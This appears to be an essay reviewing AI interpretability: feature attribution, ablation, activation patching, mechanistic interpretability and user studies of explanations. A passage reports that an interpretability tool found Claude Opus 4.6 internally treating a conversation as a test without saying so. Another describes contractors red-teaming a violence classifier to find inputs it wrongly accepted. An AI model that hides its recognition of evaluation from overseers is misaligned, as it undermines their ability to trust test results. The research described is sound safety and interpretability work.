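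This defence is compatible with the theorem because it relies on the experiment to catch mistakes. I think it works, provided there is evidence from each field separately that attributions lead scientists to good hypotheses more often than chance would. If the scores were no better than guesses, the biologist could just as well pick her next experiment at random. Another of Oh's arguments is that a reliable method can justify a belief even if nobody can follow its inner workings. But the theorem puts the reliability of these methods in doubt, at least when the belief is about what a model would do.

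Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, want to replace such methods where the stakes are high. They call SHAP a prime example of a provable lack of rigour and favour symbolic methods, which use formal logic to derive explanations from the model. But Oh cites proofs that for most models of any complexity, finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is computationally intractable.

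Günther and colleagues take a position between these that seems the most sensible. They consider uninformative explanations acceptable for exploring data or debugging code, but not where people need to rely on them. A developer who suspects from a bad attribution that her model depends on postcodes can change a postcode and find out in a few seconds. But an applicant whose bank advises her based on an equally bad attribution may spend two years paying off a debt before she learns that doing so made no difference.

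## Does finding the parts that matter show how a system works?

Researchers can also measure influence inside a system by disabling its parts one at a time. Biologists have long done this with brains, but they have trouble checking their conclusions because nobody knows how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried it on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

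Jonas and Kording used a simulation that tracks each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The simulated chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether the chip still drew each game's first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
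| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.)

None of the 186 transistors that stopped a single game is dedicated to that game, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because a fault in it stops only Donkey Kong. Each transistor belongs to a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding two binary digits, and any program can use that circuit. A fault may stop one game but not another because the two run different instructions as they start up. Jonas and Kording doubt that the results would carry over to other games. The 1,565 transistors that made no difference to these three games may still matter to a fourth.

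Electrical engineering students learn a different account of the chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts the instruction calls for, such as the arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Someone who knows this can work out what the chip will do with a program nobody has run before. The account barely mentions individual transistors, and nobody could have guessed it from the table.

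More data didn't help much. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment. They picked out transistors whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they knew these had no direct role in setting it.

The test was harsh, with three games, one kind of damage and a pass-or-fail result. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. They also say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them. Disabling parts is a good way to test an idea about how a system works, but it requires having the idea first.

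### Which parameters can a network do without?

Engineers have a practical reason to look for unimportant parts of a neural network, because a smaller network runs faster. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), wanted to delete the parameters that would add least to the network's error, which measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. Deleting each parameter in turn and measuring the error again would have taken far too long. They estimated the increase with a formula instead:

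½ × h × w²

Here w is the parameter and h is the curvature of the error, meaning how quickly the error's slope changes as the parameter moves. Training has brought the error to a minimum with respect to every parameter, so every slope is zero, and a local sensitivity analysis, which relies on slopes, would rank all the parameters equally. The parameters still differ in how steeply the error climbs as they move away from that minimum. If the error follows a parabola with curvature h, moving the parameter from w to zero raises the error by ½·h·w².

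The three-dial machine has two parameters we could delete, the ½ in front of x3 and an unwritten 1 in front of x1·x2. Suppose the error is the average squared difference between the display and what it should show, with the dials set at random as before. The curvature is then 2/9 for the 1 and 2/3 for the ½, which gives scores of 1/9 and 1/12. These match the variances of the two terms from our Sobol calculation, so here the pruning score is the same kind of weight, attached to a parameter instead of an input. Deleting the 1 does only a third more damage than deleting the ½, though we would have judged it twice as important by size alone.

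Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting the parameters with the lowest scores did much less damage than deleting the smallest ones. Deleting them at random did so much damage that the results wouldn't fit on the same graph. When they retrained the network after the deletions, it could lose about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, and still perform almost as well.

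The scores for an earlier network, with 10,000 parameters, surprised the researchers. Large groups of parameters seemed expendable, and the researchers managed to remove an entire layer. The average squared error rose tenfold on the training examples and by 50% on new ones, yet the smaller network misread slightly fewer new digits. The layer's importance therefore depends on whether we care about squared error or misread digits.

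The score also treats each parameter as if it were the only one deleted. Suppose a network adds two parameters, both equal to 1, and the correct total is 2. The error is the squared difference from 2. Deleting either parameter produces an error of 1, as its score predicts. Adding the scores predicts an error of 2 for deleting both, but the actual error is 4. In the digit network, the summed scores predicted performance well for about the first 800 deletions. After that, the network did worse than predicted, partly because of joint effects like this one. A table of all the joint effects would have had around 6.5 million entries.

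### When a few combinations are enough

The same two parameters also show how weights can lead to real understanding. If we raise a and lower b by the same amount, a + b stays at 2 and the error stays at zero. The network's behaviour depends only on this sum, so the difference between a and b could be anything.

The physicists James Sethna and Mark Transtrum and their colleagues have found a milder version of this in models from many parts of science. They call such models "sloppy". A model of the chemistry inside a cell may have dozens of parameters that nobody can measure accurately and still predict well, because a few "stiff" combinations of parameters control most of its predictions. The other combinations can change a great deal with little effect.

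Sethna and Transtrum think this helps to explain why simple theories work. When a drop of ink spreads through still water, each molecule's path depends on countless collisions. But to predict how the stain will spread, a physicist needs little more than one number, the diffusion constant. The collisions matter only through their effect on that number, so the theory can leave out nearly everything else about the molecules and fit on one line.

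This is probably the best case for the view that knowing what matters amounts to understanding, but it depends on weighting the right things. In the small network, a and b have equal scores, so ranking them would not lead anyone to a + b. The physicist also has to recognise the important combination as something meaningful, like a rate of spreading, which is close to what Strevens means by grasp. Some systems also can't be simplified by ignoring most of their parts. Almost half of the microprocessor's transistors were essential to all three games, so an engineer who wants a simple account of the chip has to find its adders and registers.

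The digit network didn't need most of its parameters, but that alone doesn't mean a short theory of it exists. The thousand or so that remained might still have worked together in a way nobody could summarise.

### Swapping activity between two runs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as a bottom-up approach that starts with neurons, layers and connections and aims to find the precise computations that turn inputs into outputs. A common first step is ablation, which means removing a part to see what changes. Other parts of the network use the removed part's output in their calculations, so the researcher has to supply a replacement, such as zero or the part's average activity. Choosing that replacement raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for the network's inputs.

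In activation patching, the replacement comes from the same network's response to another input. The researcher chooses two inputs that differ in the respect she cares about and runs the network on both. She then repeats the first run with one part's activity copied from the second run, and checks how far the output moves towards the second output. Li and colleagues similarly replaced activity inside Qwen3 with activity from a different sentence.

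We can try this on the version of the three-dial machine that multiplies indirectly, by taking a quarter of (x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)². In the first run, the dials are at 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and the display shows 0.3. In the second run, we turn dial 2 to −0.5, and the display shows −0.3. The last two columns of the table show how much the first run's display changes when we set each part to zero or patch it.

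| Part | First run | Second run | Set to zero | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the sum | 1.21 | 0.01 | −0.3025 | −0.3 |
| Square of the difference | 0.01 | 1.21 | +0.0025 | −0.3 |

The square of the difference hardly seems to matter with ablation, but with patching it matters exactly as much as the square of the sum. Both results are correct. In the first run, nearly all of the 0.3 on the display comes from the square of the sum. When dial 2 changes sign, though, the display changes sign because both squares change, and each accounts for half of the drop. Someone who wants to know how the machine handles negative numbers would learn more from patching.

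Patching takes one run for every part, which is too slow for a network with millions of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each part's activity by the slope of the output with respect to that activity:

(activity in second run − activity in first run) × slope in first run

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every part, so the researcher needs only that pass and two ordinary runs. The formula is closely related to gradient times input and has the same weakness.

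An example is the previous step in the machine, where it has computed the sum and the difference but not yet squared them. Between the two runs, the sum falls from 1.1 to 0.1 and the difference rises from 0.1 to 1.1. Patching either one lowers the display by 0.3, as before. But in the first run the slopes are 0.55 for the sum and −0.05 for the difference, so attribution patching estimates effects of −0.55 and −0.05. This makes the sum appear eleven times as important as the difference, although they are equally important. Averaging the slope between the two runs, as Integrated Gradients does, gives an estimate of −0.3 for both but takes more computation. A sensible compromise is to use attribution patching to find promising parts and then patch those directly.

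### Parts with a backup

Suppose a system outputs max(a, b), the larger of a and b, and both are 1. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still 1. An analyst who removes one part at a time will give both a score of zero and may conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces the output to zero.

Even an imperfect backup can hide a part's role. If b is 0.9, removing a lowers the output by only 0.1, even though a alone was determining it. So a small effect can mean that a part does very little, or that another part can do the same job. The only way to tell is to remove parts together, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part, and twenty parts have more than a million.

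Jonas and Kording point out that brains raise the same difficulty, because healthy regions can take over from damaged ones. When a pruned network is retrained, its remaining parameters can similarly take over from the deleted ones. Le Cun and colleagues therefore showed that their network could learn to do without the 60% of parameters they deleted, but it may have been using many of them beforehand.

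Large effects can also mislead. The microprocessor has a clock signal that keeps its circuits in step. Stopping the clock would stop every game, even though the clock does not draw the pictures.

### From scores to a diagram

A diagram of how a system works needs named parts and the connections between them, and researchers must be able to test it by intervening on the system. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for drawing such diagrams, called attribution graphs, for language models. They first train a substitute made of simpler units for some of the model's layers. They label each unit by looking at the text that activates it. Then, for one prompt, they calculate how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the model's next word, and leave out the weak connections.

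In one example, a model is asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Input attribution could show that the words "Dallas" and "capital" both mattered. The graph also shows an intermediate step, with units for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. That step suggested a test that a list of input weights wouldn't have. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

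The links in the graph are still attributions, so the earlier points about baselines and interactions apply to them. The substitute may also work differently from the layers it replaces, as critics say of LIME's simplified models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make this objection to all methods that model a network's activity in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They say these methods have taught researchers a lot about what networks represent, but that the explanations are hard to relate to the parameters that do the computing. That makes it difficult to edit a network predictably or to know how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

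Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to split up the network's parameters. A layer's parameters form a large table of connection strengths, which we can write as a sum of simpler tables, much as we can write 5 as 3 + 2. Each simpler table responds to one pattern in the incoming activity and outputs one pattern. We can do this in endless ways, so they impose conditions. The pieces must add up to the original parameters, and each should be as simple as possible. The network should need as few of them as possible for any given text. Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must leave the output unchanged.

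The last condition deals with backups. In the case of max(a, b), nobody could declare both parts unneeded, because removing them together would ruin the output. (Declaring either one needed and the other unneeded would pass, so the choice between them still looks arbitrary.)

Nobody can test every combination of pieces in a real network. The first version of the method (Braun et al., 2025) used attributions to estimate which pieces each input needed. The second (Bushnaq et al., 2025) removed random combinations. The 2026 version is a much tougher test because it searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage. A second neural network learns to predict which pieces each word of a text requires.

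Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They could interpret many of the pieces, including some that spanned the model's built-in divisions, and drew attribution graphs showing how pieces worked together. They also used what they had learned to rewrite the part of the model that predicts emoticons by hand, and the model changed as they intended. Páez counts the ability to repair a system as a sign of understanding, so by his standard they understood that part of the model.

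GPT-3, already an old model, has about 2,600 times as many parameters. The method also assumes that networks are modular, using different parts for different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy examples.

### Perhaps the parts were there all along

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata disputes that researchers need to break networks into new parts. They usually do this because single neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so unrelated concepts share neurons and have to be separated before anything can be studied.

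Cammarata helped to find the original evidence for this and now thinks he misread it. He argues that most of the odd combinations arise as a neuron's job gradually widens during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. From early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

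A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. A forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), highlights the paper's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises the model's error by only 2.9%. If that holds widely, researchers could ignore most of what happens inside a network on any particular text and draw diagrams of it much more easily.

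According to the reply, people wanted to reverse-engineer language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested. A small average error is less reassuring for that purpose, because the behaviour that matters may be rare. Names for neurons have a similar limitation. Researchers name a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it, and the name may fail on other texts, as "Donkey Kong transistor" would have failed on a fourth game.

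### The case for mechanisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make the philosophical case for this kind of research. They accept that methods like LIME answer narrow questions well. But they argue that we can't combine such answers into an account of how a whole system works, and that we need one to predict what the system will do in new situations.

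CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, illustrates the difference between finding the parts that matter and showing how a system works. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution map could have highlighted the label, but it wouldn't have explained why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Inside the model, researchers found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows this can predict that other labels will also cause misclassifications.

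Their main case is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Olah, Cammarata and others. The team found neurons that seemed to detect curves. To learn how these worked, they generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families, and followed the connections back from the curve detectors. Early neurons detected simple stripe-like patterns. Later ones combined these into short lines, then longer lines and rough curves, and finally curves.

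The team also checked whether the neurons were responding only to a handful of familiar curved objects. They tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons still responded. Then one of the team followed the explanation to build a curve detector, setting all the connection strengths by hand. It responded to images in much the same way as the original. The original uses about 50,000 parameters to carry out a procedure that can be described in a few English sentences.

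Kästner and Crook consider the hand-built copy a severe test because it would probably have failed if the explanation were wrong. It is much more demanding than removing a part and watching the output get worse. The team could state the rule and describe the mechanism, by the tests set out earlier. Kästner and Crook say this work differs from ordinary attribution in how researchers combine methods and use each result to refine the next hypothesis, though the individual methods may be the same.

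Some critics think that finding the functional parts of a model with billions of parameters is hopeless. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to study parameters one by one, since the same patterns recur throughout a network and computers can do some of the searching. Other critics suspect that processing is spread so widely across a network that there are no separate parts to find. Kästner and Crook treat this as a matter of degree that only further research can settle. They point out that a functional part may be a group of neurons or a pattern across many, and needn't match anything the programmers designed.

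Another objection is that biologists still can't explain the brain after decades of similar work. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers know everything about how a network was built and can perform any experiment on it they like. But Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their microprocessor, which was far smaller, and their methods still failed. The better answer is that Jonas and Kording were testing whether standard methods of analysis would reveal the chip's organisation by themselves, whereas the curve-detector team proposed a specific mechanism and tried to disprove it.

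The curve detectors were also a favourable case, because people already know what a curve is and can see at a glance whether a picture contains one. Cammarata recalls that the team could interpret almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer when they first studied it, which he now blames on the model's design and the weak tools of the time. So the study shows that researchers can explain part of a network in this way, but it falls well short of the whole-system account that Kästner and Crook want.

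Kästner and Crook concede that the work is slow and expensive, that it may only be worth doing where mistakes would be serious, and that developers might release new models faster than anyone can explain the old ones. They hope that findings about one model will carry over to the next, and suggest that society could require some explanation of this kind before adopting a risky system, even if that causes delays.

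### Settling for less than a complete account

Two of the best-known teams in the field have since narrowed their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). His team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey reports that complete accounts have proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to make AI safer either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

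That doesn't show complete accounts are impossible. Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the worry that newer ones do more reasoning without writing it down. Less than two months earlier, Cammarata wrote that the prospects for understanding networks might be far better than he had feared. But after years of work by well-funded teams with full access to their models, nobody has an account of a leading language model that compares with what a student learns about the 6502.

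Anthropic's team has had more success at translating a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a pattern of activity in plain text and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, although it hadn't said so in its replies.

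Such a description is easier to use than a score, because someone monitoring the model can read it and decide whether to worry. But it covers only what the activity represents at one moment, not how the network arrived there. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

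## Do people understand a model better when shown attributions?

Attributions leave many what-if questions open in theory, but people might still learn a lot from them because they see more than one example, already know something about loans or wolves, and can make a good guess without being certain. Researchers usually test this with forward simulation, the least demanding of the four tests described earlier, in which people predict a model's outputs for new cases.

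Such a test can easily give a misleading result. People learn from examples even without explanations, so a fair comparison needs predictions from people who have seen the same examples without explanations. If the model is usually right, people can predict its output by answering the question themselves, so the test has to include many of the model's mistakes. An explanation can also reveal the model's answer. LIME's output, for example, includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it during the test can read off the prediction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiment that dealt with all of these problems.

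### Early experiments

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some studied a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made one round of predictions without explanations and another with them. After they saw LIME's weights for the income model, their accuracy rose by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. For the film review model, it rose by only 1 point. None of the other four kinds of explanation, including one that combined all the rest, produced a clear gain on either model.

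About half of these predictions were answers to what-if questions, in which students saw a case and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case. On these questions LIME's gain was 5 points, with a margin of error of 11, so it may have helped a good deal or not at all. The only clear gain, of 9.5 points, came from a method that gave importance scores together with the most similar case the model had learned.

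One of the what-if questions used a review that called a film bittersweet and "rich with human events". The model classified the review as positive, but classified an altered version with three words replaced as negative. LIME had listed all three words, but each had a weight smaller than 0.04 and LIME's starting value was 0.91, so someone adding up those numbers would not have expected the classification to change.

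Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with images in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most groups also saw an attribution map for each image. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last round for some of the groups.

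| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

The model that sorted wolves from huskies relied on the background, like the one LIME had exposed, and people could see this in the maps. Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions of a picture, raised their accuracy by 21 points. Several methods also helped, though less, with the leaves, which came from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. No method helped with the foxes, where the model often confused two species.

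Colin and colleagues think this is because an attribution map shows where to look but not what matters there. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to how pointed they are or how broad at the base. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two kinds of image looked more alike. But they compared only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.

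They also scored each method on a standard automatic test, which deletes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people than the others, and perhaps slightly less useful. The accuracy of an attribution probably makes some difference, but the methods also differ in how cluttered their maps look, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

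### Highlighting of known accuracy

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only the accuracy of the attributions. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so they simulated the classifier. They generated curves that wandered at random for 200 points, then added a 30-point bump or dip at a random place in each. The simulated classifier always put curves with an added bump in Class A and those with an added dip in Class B. The random wandering also produced bumps and dips of about the same size, so without help it was hard to tell which one determined the class.

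The help was coloured highlighting in the style of an attribution map. For one group of participants, it covered exactly the stretch of curve that decided the class. For the other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct and the rest covered a neighbouring stretch that didn't affect the answer. Everyone practised predicting the AI's answers on 20 curves and saw the actual answer after each prediction. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves without feedback. The highlighting remained visible during this test, but it couldn't reveal the answer because it was as likely to mark a dip as a bump.

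Two hundred people with at least a bachelor's degree took part. In the table, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Correct highlighting | People | Mean accuracy | Named the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

People with 70% or 55% correct highlighting did clearly worse than people with fully correct highlighting, and hardly better than chance. Performance at 70% was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall at 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop as large as two extra errors in 20. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the true difference could be anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. So highlighting seems to stop helping once enough of it is wrong, but the experiment can't locate that point. Designers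 of attribution methods often compete over differences about as large as the one between 85% and 100%, and it remains unclear whether their users would benefit.

The average scores hide a split among the participants. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% correct highlighting, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what to do, rather than making everyone a little less accurate.

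Even with perfect highlighting, participants had to realise that the shape of the curve under the colour mattered, not the position of the colour or the overall trend of the curve. Some never did. When asked how the AI decided, 23 of the 200 people described only the highlighting, for instance by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas". People looking at a highlighted fox also have to work out what it is about the highlighted area that matters.

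### Predicting well and naming the wrong pattern

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked all participants what pattern the AI used. Two raters sorted the answers by whether they mentioned local peaks or troughs (the right pattern), named something else, or named no pattern in the curve. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct highlighting, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none.

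In this group, 23 people passed the prediction test, 14 stated the rule correctly, and 12 did both. A researcher who used only one of these tests would have credited some people with understanding who failed the other.

The 9 who named the wrong pattern may have learned to link a shape with a class without being able to say how, much as players learned to control the sugar factory. Or they may have followed some other rule that usually gave the same answers. Part of the mismatch could come from the sorting, since an abstract pattern is hard to describe in a sentence or two, and the two sorters at first disagreed about 27 of the 200 answers. An answer that only mentioned "peaks" could count as correct even if the person had no clear idea how to use them.

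Some people could also name the rule without predicting well. With 85% correct highlighting, 17 people named the rule, but only 8 of those got 16 or more curves right. Someone who knows that bumps and dips matter can still pick the wrong one when part of the highlighting is in the wrong place.

The artificial task made this experiment possible but limits how far the results apply. The rule was simple and involved a single stretch of each curve. The highlighting went wrong only by being shifted sideways, whereas real attributions can be noisy or biased towards bright pixels. Baer and colleagues also chose curves that meant nothing to anyone. A cardiologist who looks at a highlighted heart trace already knows which shapes to look for, so she might get more out of imperfect highlighting or notice that it was wrong. Every group saw some highlighting, so the experiment can't show whether bad highlighting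 misled people or merely failed to help them.

### Adding up the bars

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud as they predicted a model's answers, whereas participants in the experiment above did not have to explain how they reached each prediction. In one task, the model used five measurements, such as alcohol and acidity, to label wines as one of two types. Some students saw plain bars showing how important each measurement was to the current answer. Others saw signed bars, whose direction also showed which type each measurement favoured.

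Students who saw no bars picked out a few measurements that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. Students who saw plain bars used several strategies. Some looked at the measurements with the longest bars and tried to recall earlier wines with similar values. Some worked out from experience which type each measurement favoured, then added up the bars for each side. A few matched the pattern of the bars and ignored the wine's actual measurements, which doesn't work well because the importance of a measurement depends on its value. Students who saw signed bars all added up the bars on each side, or just the longest ones.

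Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer model of the user. In the strategies that rely on memory, each earlier case gets a weight of

e^(−αd) / √t

where d is how much that case differs from the new one on the measurements the person attends to, t is the time since she saw it, and α is how sharply she distinguishes between cases. Cases that have faded too much drop out. The chance that she answers "Type 1" is the share of the total weight that belongs to remembered Type 1 cases. A wine she saw four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago. A person who works like this has no stored weight for alcohol or acidity, although a researcher could still estimate one from her answers.

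They then tested 335 people online, using models that predicted wine type, a person's income or the type of forest on a piece of land. Each person practised on ten cases and then predicted the answers for new ones, some with bars and some without. Each person then repeated the procedure. The table gives the average proportion of correct predictions.

| | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
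| Never saw bars | 0.684 | 0.580 | 0.613 |
| Plain bars in view | 0.801 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| Plain bars removed | 0.737 | 0.586 | 0.691 |
| Signed bars in view | 0.858 | 0.947 | 0.838 |
| Signed bars removed | 0.797 | 0.566 | 0.667 |

People with signed bars in view did far better than people who never saw any. On the forest data the difference was 37 percentage points, larger than any gain in the earlier experiments. But signed bars nearly reveal the model's answer. If the scores satisfy completeness, a person can add them up and tell which way the model decided without looking at the case. On the three-dial machine with every dial at 1, a person who sees three bars of ½ can work out that the display shows 1½ without suspecting that the machine multiplies anything.

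This would also help explain why people did best on the forest data. The forest bars came from SHAP, which satisfies completeness, while the bars for income and wine came from LIME, whose weights needn't add up exactly. In ordinary use, the model's answer appears next to the bars, so being able to work it out from them helps little.

The results without bars better show what people had learned about the models, and they are much less impressive. Forest accuracy fell from 95% to 57%, slightly below that of people who had never seen a bar. Rawshan and colleagues describe a significant lasting benefit as the general trend, but their detailed comparisons support this only for people who had seen plain bars on the wine data. After their signed bars were removed, people still averaged 11 points more than the no-bar group on income and 5 points more on wine. Neither difference was statistically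 significant, but there may still be a modest lasting benefit.

Rawshan and colleagues fitted each strategy to each person's answers to find out what people did once the bars were gone. Depending on the dataset, between 32% and 65% of those who had seen signed bars seemed to keep adding up contributions from memory. The others went back to looking at a few measurements. Random guessing best fit the answers of about 14% of all participants.

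Their model closely reproduced the average accuracy of each group, but they had fitted it to the same people. Two standard machine-learning models also scored better than theirs for people who saw signed bars, on a measure that penalises extra parameters. Hoffman's warning about formulas for clinical judgement also applies here, since a model can match someone's answers without reaching them the way she does. The students' own words are better evidence that people use these strategies, though 20 students may not have revealed every strategy.

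### Finding inputs that fool a classifier

Attributions seem more useful when people can act on them and check the result straight away. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject passages of fiction in which someone gets hurt. They then had contractors look for violent passages that it wrongly accepted, so that they could train it on them. The contractors had an editing tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. They took about 13 minutes to find such a passage with the tool, compared with 20 minutes without it. After further training of the classifier, the times rose to 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it.

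The suggested replacements may explain part of the improvement, so these times don't isolate the effect of the highlighting. The work still took a great deal of human effort, and the contractors were searching among small changes to a passage they already had. But this is a real benefit on a task that someone needed to do, and most of the experiments on prediction don't show one.

The contractors used the highlighting to choose which word to change, then looked at the new score to see whether the change had worked, so they didn't need to predict the classifier. If an attribution was wrong, they lost a few seconds. The participants in Colin and colleagues' study who discovered the snow in the wolf pictures got similar help. A map that draws attention to the background suggests an idea that anyone with access to the model can test with one more photograph.

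### The feeling of understanding

People who can't run the model again have to judge for themselves how much an explanation has taught them, and they seem to do this badly. Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model gave its answer. Higher ratings didn't reliably go with more correct answers to what-if questions. For the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and 5 percentage points.

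In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of the people with fully correct highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% of those with 70% correct highlighting and 37% of those with 55%. Both of the latter groups' accuracy was close to chance. Ratings of understanding correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the highlighting was fully correct, but mostly almost not at all when it wasn't, so people's confidence was least informative when the explanation was poor and they most needed a warning.

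In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tracked how well people thought they understood a model. They showed 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 people online a table of loan requests with the model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The cells were coloured by SHAP score. Participants explored the table and rated their understanding from 1 to 7, then rated it again after writing an explanation of how the model worked, after answering eight questions about its predictions, and after seeing their results.

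The online group first saw the table without SHAP scores and rated their understanding at 4.33 on average. This rose to 4.75 when they saw the scores, then fell to 3.64 after they saw their test results. By the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the supervised group had lowered their ratings. On average, the supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Nobody took the test without seeing SHAP scores first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores helped.

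Chromik and colleagues describe this as a case of the "illusion of explanatory depth", which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil identified in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a study of memory and the illusion, describes their method. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and rated their understanding lower afterwards. Participants overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

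People may confuse these two kinds of knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that someone who wonders whether she knows how a device works may instead answer the easier question of whether she can operate it. SHAP scores could encourage a similar mistake. Chromik and colleagues point out that people who can name a system's main parts often assume they understand the whole, and a table with coloured columns for credit history and number of dependants makes the parts easy to name.

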